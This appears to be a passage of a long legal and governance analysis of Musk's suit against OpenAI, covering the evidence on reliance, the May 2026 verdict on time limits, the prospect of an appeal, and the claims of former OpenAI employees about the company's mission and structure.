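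Even on the innocent reading, Brockman had already told Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and he didn't correct her or Musk once he decided otherwise. In January he repeated the assurance in weaker words. The notes are therefore better evidence that he let Musk keep believing something he no longer believed himself than that he lied in September. The difference would have mattered in court if Musk had kept his claim of promissory fraud. It matters less morally, because Scanlon's principles of due care and loss prevention both cover a speaker who sees that he has created a false expectation and does nothing about it.

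Another line gives Musk some support on the moral question. Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". But Brockman objected to leaving Musk out. He doesn't seem to have thought that a conversion with Musk on board would wrong anyone, so the note is better evidence of a duty to a co-founder than to donors or the public.

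### Tesla and the suspected swindle

OpenAI's best evidence against reliance was Musk's own proposal that it attach itself to Tesla. OpenAI argued that someone who wanted to make it part of a car company couldn't have been counting on it to remain a charity. Musk could answer that he had insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor", and that a charity can take a company's money without becoming part of the company.

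The date of Musk's Tesla proposal affects how much it weakens his case. In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers places the proposal among the 2017 talks in one passage and in February 2018 in another, citing the same exhibit both times. If the later date is right, Musk made the proposal more than four months after demanding that OpenAI stay a nonprofit.

Musk's testimony at trial didn't help his case either. The Daily Journal reported that he told the jury he had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of the equity. Altman and Brockman said that he had demanded control, stopped the funding when they refused, tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla and then abandoned it. The accounts differ about who behaved badly, but in both, Musk was bargaining over a for-profit company in which he would have had a large part.

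In his deposition, Musk had said he suspected a swindle in which the others' real goal was "a closed-source maximum-profit entity". He said he agreed to keep giving once he "understood what the forward structure was" and that the nonprofit, open-source mission continued. His account of doubt followed by reassurance is coherent, but his much smaller payments afterwards only partly fit it.

### What Musk learned from 2018 to 2020

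After Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI told him in stages about its plans for a company. Each stage can count as a warning, but most also contained something to reassure him.

| Date | What happened | Why it was a warning | What Musk could say in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP; he didn't respond | It showed that OpenAI was planning a for-profit company | It was only a draft |
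| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement; he didn't respond | It described a company with outside investors | It said investors "should never expect a profit" |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announced the company; Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it | He knew that the company existed and wanted people to know he had no share in it | OpenAI said that the mission came ahead of investors' returns |
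| July 2019 | Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment | A large commercial investor now had a stake | The return was capped |
| September 2020 | Musk made his last payment, and wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | He had apparently concluded that OpenAI was no longer independent | He was complaining about one licence, and hadn't seen the terms of the investment |

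Musk called OpenAI's disclosures "bare bones", and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the two most important facts. One was that the caps on profit came to more than $250 billion, which makes the advice never to expect a profit look rather misleading. The other was that the nonprofit had moved nearly all its intellectual property to the new company, which a donor wouldn't necessarily expect on hearing that his charity was starting a subsidiary.

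But Musk didn't ask, even though he had been co-chair, Altman was writing to him directly, and people close to him were receiving information about OpenAI's plans. He also kept paying. If he spread his last payments of just under $10 million evenly from February 2018 to September 2020, roughly $6 million came after OpenAI LP became public knowledge. Those payments suggest that he was willing to accept a capped-profit company under a nonprofit's control. That supports his claim that only the later deals alarmed him, but makes it hard to argue that his payments depended on there being no company at all.

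### What Microsoft knew

In March 2018, weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied to his colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that the donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

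Musk used the email as evidence that Microsoft knew about the breach of trust he accused it of aiding. A jury may infer such knowledge from circumstances, and Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk had shown enough to go to trial. She also cited notes of an October 2020 meeting. As she read them, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because they were "effectively owning" OpenAI. According to the same notes, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of needing to think through Musk's view of "closed openai".

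Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk. OpenAI's application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and in each investment contract OpenAI promised that the deal would not break its obligations to anyone else. At trial Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that the investments broke any commitment.

Scott's email is weak evidence that Microsoft knew of a legal duty, because he was asking a question, and about a different venture from the one Microsoft later invested in. The email is much better evidence that relying on OpenAI's founding mission was reasonable. Scott had no reason to take Musk's side, yet he assumed that large donors had paid for open research and would object to a closed company. Microsoft had a doubt and then accepted OpenAI's assurance, which is roughly what Musk says he did.

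### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Over eleven days of testimony, nine jurors heard more than twenty witnesses, including the four founders who had argued over OpenAI's future in 2017. The jury was advisory, which federal courts allow when the parties have no right to a jury trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, though she had said she would probably follow it. She planned to decide any remedies herself.

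Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the evidence that most helped Musk on the question of what OpenAI had promised. In 2015, Altman texted Musk asking for $30 million over five years. Musk answered that they should discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Some weeks later, Altman said he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

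Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that this exchange set a condition on the gifts. It shows that Altman asked for the money and then described what it was for, which is more than the early emails in the March 2025 order show. But wanting to discuss governance isn't the same as setting terms, and Altman didn't say in his description how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

OpenAI argued that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said his donations came without conditions and that the company needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, then worth about $200 billion, as proof that nobody had stolen the charity.

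Much of the closing argument was about who was telling the truth. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quotes Molo telling the jurors that the defendants couldn't win unless they believed Altman. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy described Musk as a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That overstates it, because Brockman's notes corroborate Musk's complaint that his co-founders weren't open with him. Her description is easier to defend if she meant his claim that he had attached terms to his gifts.

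The jury instructions were also slightly worse for Musk than the January 2026 order. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier used the example of a gift to a hospital for medical research, but she told the jurors about a gift for research "on a particular disease", according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. A gift for safe, open AI looks more like the earlier, broader example.

OpenAI also raised two defences based on Musk's conduct, laches and unclean hands. Laches bars a claim when the claimant's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side, even if no fixed deadline has passed. Unclean hands bars a claim when the claimant has acted unconscionably in the same matter, and OpenAI cited Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a rival business. Out of the jury's hearing, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the "entire trial is a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit AI company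 himself.

The judge also kept most evidence about AI safety out of the trial, although safety was a large part of the founding mission. Even a full verdict would therefore have dealt mainly with OpenAI's legal form, its openness and who got rich.

### The deadlines

A statute of limitations sets how long a person has to sue. Under the instructions in Musk's case, that period began when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim, even if he didn't understand the law or hadn't seen every document. The jurors had to count back from the day he sued to the cut-off date and decide whether the period had begun before it.

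| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Date of suit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI nonprofit | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of trust | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

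OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited Musk's September 2020 comment that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. The lawyer argued that if Musk believed this at the time, he had known enough to sue Microsoft more than a year before the cut-off.

Musk answered that Microsoft's investments of 2019 and 2021 hadn't troubled him, but that the $10 billion deal of January 2023 broke the trust. Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color". Musk's side said the deal had removed the caps on profit, which isn't quite right, because Microsoft's return was still capped. But it was five times the size of the previous deal and gave Microsoft wider rights to the technology.

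Local News Matters points out that both sides were in an awkward position. OpenAI had to argue that it had done nothing wrong and that Musk should have noticed the wrong years earlier. These arguments are compatible, because OpenAI could say that if creating a for-profit company was a breach, everyone could see it in 2019. Musk's difficulty was greater. The transfer of staff and intellectual property in 2019 looked more like taking a charity's assets than anything that happened in 2023, so his most natural example of a breach fell before the cutoff date. He could rely on it only by persuading the jury that he'd had no way of finding out.

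If Musk had not withdrawn his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, the cut-off for a three-year claim would have moved back to February 2021. The evidence from 2017 to 2020 would still have predated the cut-off, so the withdrawal probably wasn't why he lost the trial.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jurors unanimously answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that they answered "yes" to whether Musk had brought the trust claim too late, and "yes" to the same question about unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions, they then skipped the other six questions. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim.

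Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, adding that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). She told the parties that a short written ruling would follow.

The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether anyone breached it, whether OpenAI had unjustly kept a benefit, or whether Microsoft knew of a breach. It also did not reach the defenses of laches and unclean hands. Some summaries wrongly describe the verdict as a finding that OpenAI did not breach a trust.

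The jurors didn't have to state on the form when the time limit had started to run. They may have chosen the 2017 suspicions, the 2019 announcement or the 2020 comment about Microsoft, and they needn't all have chosen the same event. It is also unclear whether they thought Musk knew he had a claim or only that he should have known.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and meant that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Molo called it "technical". Savitt is right that the jury made a real finding about Musk, who it decided had enough information to sue years before he did. But the time limit doesn't depend on a claimant's motive, so Savitt's account of why Musk waited is his own interpretation. On the other side, the trial lawyer James Rubinowitz pointed out in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*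 that Brockman's notes and the rest of the evidence remain public whatever the verdict. Anyone asking whether OpenAI owes its early supporters something can still use them.

### Why complaints and reassurances both hurt Musk

A claimant who relied on a mission needs to show that it mattered to him, and the best evidence is usually that he complained when it seemed to be in danger. Musk's ultimatum is this kind of evidence. But a complaint also shows that he saw the danger, and from then on the defendant can argue that he should have investigated and sued. A donor who never complained has less trouble with the deadline for suing but much more trouble proving reliance.

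The two rules could be consistent in principle, because if it was still reasonable to trust OpenAI in 2019, Musk had no reason to sue then and the time limit should not have started to run. In practice, they require different amounts of evidence. Suspicion alone doesn't necessarily make reliance unreasonable, as the January ruling on fraud showed, but facts that would make a sensible person ask questions may be enough to start the time limit. A donor can therefore reasonably keep trusting a charity while her time to sue is already running out.

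Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab to which Ada donated, announces a subsidiary in the first year, and the director assures her that the nonprofit will stay in charge. If she sues immediately, a judge may well ask what harm she has suffered. If she believes the director and waits until the subsidiary has taken over the lab in the fifth year, she may be told that the first announcement should have alerted her.

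Reassurances help a plaintiff to some extent, as they helped Musk get to trial. But they don't pause the time limit for any fixed period, and a new warning can cancel their effect. Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit in September 2017 may explain why Musk didn't sue that autumn, but it can't explain why he ignored a term sheet for a for-profit company in August 2018.

California law partly addresses wrongs that happen in stages. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cites on the time limit, the state's Supreme Court held that when a wrong recurs, the time limit can run separately for each instance. Musk made a similar argument about the 2023 deal. The argument is stronger when each step is a separate wrong, as with a monthly overcharge, than when the later steps carry out a plan that was visible from the start. A cautious donor could also ask the charity to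 sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline while the two sides talk.

### Whether the verdict lets people take charities quietly

Musk accused Judge Gonzalez Rogers of creating "a precedent to loot charities". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". The accusation is weak because OpenAI had twice asked her to dismiss the case as filed too late, at the start and again before trial, and she refused both times. If she had wanted to end the case on that ground, she could have tried to do so without a jury.

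His warning about precedent is also exaggerated. A jury's finding about what one man knew doesn't bind any other court or the state. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring an action to enforce a charitable trust, so people who take over a charity may still face a suit after its donors have run out of time to bring one.

The better argument behind the rhetoric is that OpenAI publicly disclosed its company's existence, but the facts that mattered most to donors, the size of the caps and the transfer of the nonprofit's intellectual property, came out later. If the time limit runs from the first vague announcement, an organisation can benefit from making its changes gradually and explaining them badly. Small donors would suffer most, because they have no one to ask and little reason to read about investment terms.

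Musk was about as far from that position as a donor can be. Altman sent him the plans before they were public, and someone who worked for him sat on the board. He could have called and asked what the cap was. OpenAI's reply is that he knew and waited, and its case that he knew is therefore strong. Savitt thinks Musk waited so that he could use the claims as a weapon, and Musk did sue after founding a competitor. But he also sued after ChatGPT had made OpenAI enormously valuable, when many people without a rival company would have become more interested in a $38 million gift. That doesn't extend the deadline, because an increase in OpenAI's value isn't a new wrong.

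Time limits on lawsuits also protect people who rely on things staying as they are. Before Musk sued, Microsoft invested some $13 billion and new employees took shares as part of their pay. Unwinding the company would have been fairly simple in 2019, but by 2024 it would have hurt many people who had done nothing wrong and who had also relied on OpenAI's public statements.

On this evidence, the verdict was reasonable in Musk's case but would be a bad model for cases brought by ordinary donors. To be fair to them, the time limit should start only when the charity discloses what it has done with its assets, in terms a non-lawyer can follow.

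### The appeal

On the day of the verdict, Musk wrote that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would find an appeal difficult. When he should have known of his claims is mainly a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. Musk has a better chance if he can find a legal mistake, for example in her instructions to the jurors on a breach that happened in stages. Even if he won the appeal, he would still have to prove that there was a trust and that OpenAI breached it.

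An appeal also faces a procedural obstacle, because a party can normally appeal only once the judge has disposed of every claim, and this trial covered only a few of Musk's. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remained, as did OpenAI's counterclaims against him. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July 2026 that could lead to a hearing for the antitrust claims, but they doubt that these claims will get far. The judge had already remarked after the verdict that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

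As of early December 2026, Musk's announcement is the only confirmed step towards an appeal, and there is no confirmation that Gonzalez Rogers has issued the written ruling she promised. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of 26 November that draws on Reuters, mentions the May defeat but not an appeal. It mostly covers a different lawsuit, unrelated to OpenAI's founding mission, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. That case is due to go before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027.

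## What OpenAI employees were told, what they gave up and how they objected

In 2015 OpenAI's founders worried more about recruiting researchers than about raising money. Musk had offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give, but many of the researchers they wanted worked for Google or Facebook, or had offers from them. Three days before the public announcement, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." His message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts made public.

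Employees can therefore easily show that OpenAI invited them to rely on its mission, but it is harder to show how many of them did and what they gave up as a result.

### How the founders recruited

Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to AI researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Two drafts said that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and gave the goal and the structure as the reasons to join anyway. The press repeated the pitch, with Fortune (2015) reporting that the founders planned to fund research for non-commercial uses.

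An April 2016 Wired article, reproduced on cur.at, reports that Brockman took ten researchers to a winery in the Napa Valley and gave them three weeks to decide whether to join OpenAI, and nine did. Rival companies then made them offers so large that Musk and Altman had to delay the announcement. One of the nine, Wojciech Zaremba, called the sums "borderline crazy". He said the offers pushed him towards OpenAI because he thought the bidders were partly trying to stop the lab from existing. Sutskever said he had left Google partly for the group of people and, "to a very large extent", for the mission.

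Both men were promoting their new employer, which makes their statements slightly less reliable. But they spoke within months of deciding to join, and they had turned down real offers.

The founders also used openness to attract recruits, but were less committed to it than recruits might have thought. In January 2016 Sutskever told the other three that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup."

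This email probably helps employees more than any other the founders wrote. A researcher who joined because OpenAI would publish its work was responding to a policy that the founders kept partly to attract people like her and expected to drop. Still, the email doesn't show a plan to deceive. Sutskever was worried about handing powerful AI to someone unscrupulous, and Brockman gave a similar warning when he told Wired that OpenAI would have "a lot of stuff that we are not quite ready to release". Anyone who joined after reading that had fair notice, but the first nine recruits had committed themselves four months earlier.

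In a 2017 interview quoted in Not for Private Gain, Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Within months the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and the staff knew about it. On 22 September 2017 Zilis told Musk that almost everyone had heard that the for-profit structure was "not happening". About six weeks later Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit structure after all.

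In January 2018, Altman planned to consult the whole team about an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to raise money, after some of the safety staff raised concerns. The founders soon dropped the idea. Employees therefore learned much more about OpenAI's plans than an ordinary donor could. This makes it easier for them to show what they heard, but harder to say that the for-profit company of 2019 surprised them.

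### Who took a pay cut

Early OpenAI staff have a reputation for working for less than they could have earned elsewhere. Readers can check this for a few of them in a February 2016 email from Brockman to Musk.

OpenAI first offered the founding team $175,000 a year, plus a small share in the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the incubator that Altman ran. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". Later recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of around $125,000, in cash or stock.

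| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms, February 2016 | Yearly gap, leaving out YC stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 and YC stock | Little or none |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, in a verbal offer | $275,000 and YC stock | About $975,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $275,000 and YC stock | $490,000 |
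| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000 with the full bonus | $500,000 |

The YC stock could narrow these gaps considerably. Brockman admitted that it was hard to value exactly, but he put 0.12 percent of it at $125,000, after a steep discount for the eight years before anyone could sell. At that rate, the founding team's 0.25 percent was worth about $260,000, bringing the package to about $535,000.

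Goodfellow probably didn't take the pay cut shown in the table. He and Tulloch were still deciding when Brockman wrote, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher." OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid Goodfellow more than $800,000, though he only started in March, and Sutskever more than $1.9 million. Sutskever may well have given up more than that. Google had tried hard to keep him, and Brockman argued in 2017 that he had in effect "contributed millions" by leaving. But his pay was still high. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, told Wired that OpenAI's people "are paid as if they are working in the industry".

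Whether Zaremba gave up pay by joining OpenAI depends on what one compares his pay with. He told Wired that he had been offered two or three times his market value. If he meant Facebook's offer of $1.25 million, his market value was between about $420,000 and $625,000, and OpenAI's package falls inside that range. The reliance measure would compare his pay with Facebook's full offer. But if Zaremba was right about the bidders' motives, Facebook might never have offered so much had OpenAI not been trying to hire him, so it isn't clear that he earned less than he would have if OpenAI hadn't existed.

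Less famous recruits had less bargaining power. Interns got $9,000 a month, against about $11,000 at Google, and Brockman thought this might have lost OpenAI a candidate. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp". This suggests that many who did join could have earned significantly more elsewhere. The belief that employees accepted lower pay is therefore best supported for researchers who joined between 2016 and early 2019, had a good offer from a big company, and weren't famous enough for OpenAI to match it.

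### Shares in what they were building

Altman's original plan, from June 2015, was to give researchers a financial upside that was "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this would remove some of the conflict between their own interests and the lab's purpose, which is why they got shares in other people's start-ups.

OpenAI reversed this in 2019 by creating OpenAI LP, a new company that it said could "attract employees with startup-like equity", subject to a cap. From then on, employees gained when OpenAI became more valuable. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale that valued the company at $500 billion.

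Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI at the 2026 trial, joined as an intern in 2017, when no shares were available. Local News Matters reports that he valued his equity at more than $10 million. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, understood that he had sold more than $10 million in equity and held millions more.

For people who stayed, money on this scale probably outweighs any financial loss. Even Zaremba's gap would have totaled only about $3 million if it had lasted for the three years before OpenAI LP existed. The loss is easier to see for someone who left before 2019. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and signed the open letter against the restructuring, may be in that position, though Hedley's pay isn't public. Those who stayed would have to argue that OpenAI took their work for one purpose and used it for another, and that shares don't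 make up for it.

By 2025 OpenAI was saying, in a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, that its structure made it harder to attract and keep "highly skilled personnel" because every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares. OpenAI wanted to restructure, so it had an interest in saying this. But if it was right, most of the people it was trying to hire by then cared more about equity than about nonprofit control.

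### The brief of twelve former employees

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk's case. Such a brief comes from people who aren't parties to a case but want to help the judge decide it. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the brief for them.

Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, names the 12 as Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. They worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, so none of them had been recruited by the 2015 announcement when it was new. At least three joined after OpenAI had investors. Those three knew they were joining a business,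 so they relied on the nonprofit's control of it.

They said OpenAI's leaders had presented the nonprofit's control as essential. According to Firstpost, the brief says Altman told staff at a meeting around the end of 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety and the public's benefit ahead of short-term gain. His words could have persuaded some of those present to stay, though not to join, since they already worked there. Staying also counts as reliance if a person could have worked elsewhere.

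Recruiters made similar points to people who worried about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Some recruits reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep OpenAI honest. This is the brief's most useful claim about reliance, because a rejected offer usually leaves written records, though names and dates would make it more useful.

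The twelve wanted the nonprofit to keep control and did not ask for money. They argued that if the nonprofit gave up control, it would "fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted by NBC San Diego) and "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or given because of OpenAI's commitments. Their best practical example was the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, because they thought shareholders would want the company to race to catch up instead. The nonprofit kept control, but OpenAI still dropped the promise.

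Markov added a three-page declaration describing agreements that OpenAI had made departing staff sign, which barred them from ever criticising the company if they wanted to keep the equity they had earned. Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, but documents with his signature later emerged. Markov concluded that Altman had lied about them and was probably lying about other things, including the Charter, which Markov called a smoke screen, "something to attract and retain idealistic talent".

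His evidence about the exit agreements is a good reason for him to have stopped trusting Altman, but a weaker reason to believe that OpenAI never meant what it said in its 2018 charter. People can write a charter sincerely and still mistreat staff six years later, and people other than Altman helped write this one.

OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. This did not address the twelve's objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control. OpenAI also pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Markov was one of them, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won, which makes it unlikely that he was speaking for gain.

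Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief a few weeks later, in a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss. She wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and didn't help her resolve the legal issues. She didn't decide whether the twelve were telling the truth. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they support a legal claim, so more facts from outsiders make little difference. Facts also normally come from witnesses whom the other side can question. Gonzalez Rogers had accepted earlier briefs from the Delaware attorney general and from Encode, an advocacy group, when she was considering whether to halt the restructuring.

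### Others who objected

Ten former employees signed the open letter Not for Private Gain in the same month. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, leaving out Hedley. Five of the ten had also signed the brief, so seventeen former employees signed at least one of the two documents. When OpenAI again mentioned Anthropic, the letter's organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

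The open letter bases its case mainly on OpenAI's charitable purpose, and hardly at all on what staff had expected. But employees have better evidence in the agreement they signed from 2019 onward, which gave the Charter priority over their shares. An employee who signed it can say that OpenAI presented the mission to her in writing as a condition of her pay. She can't easily complain, though, about anything the Charter left open, such as how much OpenAI would publish.

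Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over how it handled security, summed up the employees' complaint: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control. Counting them, at least nineteen former employees objected publicly under their own names.

The nineteen are a small share of the people who have worked at OpenAI, but the number who relied on its structure could be much larger. Anyone bound by an exit agreement risked losing equity by speaking, and anyone with equity could lose money if the restructuring failed. Current employees also had their jobs to consider. But most of the nineteen worked on safety or policy and were probably more interested in governance than the average engineer. It would be a mistake to treat them as a representative sample of the staff.

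### Former employees at the trial

Musk's lawyers presented some of this evidence to the jury by calling Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, to testify. She said that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. She joined in 2021, when OpenAI was "very research-focused", and watched it become more of a product company. OpenAI later dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and closed another safety team. She left in 2024 because she saw no other job there doing the work she cared about.

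OpenAI already had a for-profit arm and a large commercial partner when Campbell took the job, and its legal form had little to do with why she left. She left because OpenAI changed how much safety research it wanted done. She gave the example of Microsoft releasing a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had reviewed it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that other teams had taken over some of the work of the two that closed.

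OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether AI development needed enormous computing power, and reporters gave different accounts of her answer. The Mendocino Voice reported that she said commercial products needed it but the mission didn't necessarily. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she accepted that building AGI probably required significant funding. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, and someone could believe that OpenAI doesn't have to build it for that to happen. She also agreed, as a "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

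Achiam, by contrast, told the jury that OpenAI was still committed to safety and to its mission. He had worked there for more than eight years and had once challenged Musk at a staff meeting for wanting to race towards AGI. His shares are a reason to be cautious about his account, as Markov's job at Anthropic is for Markov's, but Achiam had worked on safety from the start and cared about it. 凤凰网 reported in July 2026 that he has since left OpenAI.

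OpenAI could also answer that the structure its former staff wanted had survived. One of its experts, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, told the jury that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over theirs than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own. That is a fair reply to someone who joined only for nonprofit control, but a weaker one to Campbell, who wanted the people in control to exercise it.

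### The staff letter of November 2023

The best evidence that most employees didn't rely on the nonprofit's control is how they responded the one time its board used that control against the chief executive. Within days of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, where Altman and Brockman had an offer to start a new AI group, unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. They also complained that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

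A board bound to put humanity before the company has to be able to say that the company's interests should give way. The Charter describes a case in which OpenAI would stop competing. If most of these employees had worked at OpenAI mainly because a nonprofit controlled it, at least a large minority would probably have defended the board's right to decide, or asked for new directors without threatening to move to a company that no nonprofit controlled.

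Some of the signatures have other explanations. The directors had barely explained their decision. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." A sale of employees' shares was also pending, as TechCrunch notes, and was unlikely to go ahead at a good price if the company collapsed. Refusing to sign is also uncomfortable once most of one's colleagues have signed.

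Two of the signatures are especially hard to interpret. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, and testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had also complained to the board about Altman. She told the jury that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. If they could sign while holding those views, a signature doesn't reveal much about what anyone else thought of the board or Altman.

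The workforce behind the letter was also very different from the one the founders had recruited. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017. Even if all of them had stayed, they would have made up about 7 percent of the staff in November 2023. Most of the signatories had joined a company that already had investors and paid in equity, and many arrived after ChatGPT had made it famous. The letter is therefore good evidence that the typical employee in 2023 put the company and its leaders ahead of the board, but we can infer little from it about the researchers who joined in 2016.

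The 700 employees also couldn't release OpenAI from any duty it owed to someone like Markov. The numbers matter more to the argument that OpenAI could foresee how much its staff would mind losing nonprofit control. After November 2023, its leaders had some reason to think most of them wouldn't mind.

### Proving why someone joined

Nearly all the former employees who say they joined for OpenAI's mission or structure said so publicly after leaving and falling out with OpenAI over it. People don't remember their own motives very well, and disappointment can make what they lost seem more important than it was at the time. Many probably also had several reasons for joining. Achiam remembered the OpenAI of 2017 as an extension of a university lab, without the usual pressure to publish. Someone who loved working there for that reason could easily believe, years later, that she had joined because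 it was a nonprofit.

The brief is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders said than of why people believed them. Twelve people gave a single account of how the leaders talked about nonprofit control, and Altman told the Senate much the same in May 2023. There should also be other witnesses to a meeting of the whole staff. But statements from an employee's colleagues can't prove that employee's own motives.

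Evidence from the time of the decision would help much more. An employee might have an email to a friend explaining why she was turning Google down, or a recruiter's message answering her question about the board. A higher-paying offer that she refused also helps, but it only shows that something other than money drew her to OpenAI, which could have been the people or the research. Cross-examination can test the rest of her account, as it did with Campbell, who kept to her account of the mission but had to concede some of OpenAI's points about funding.

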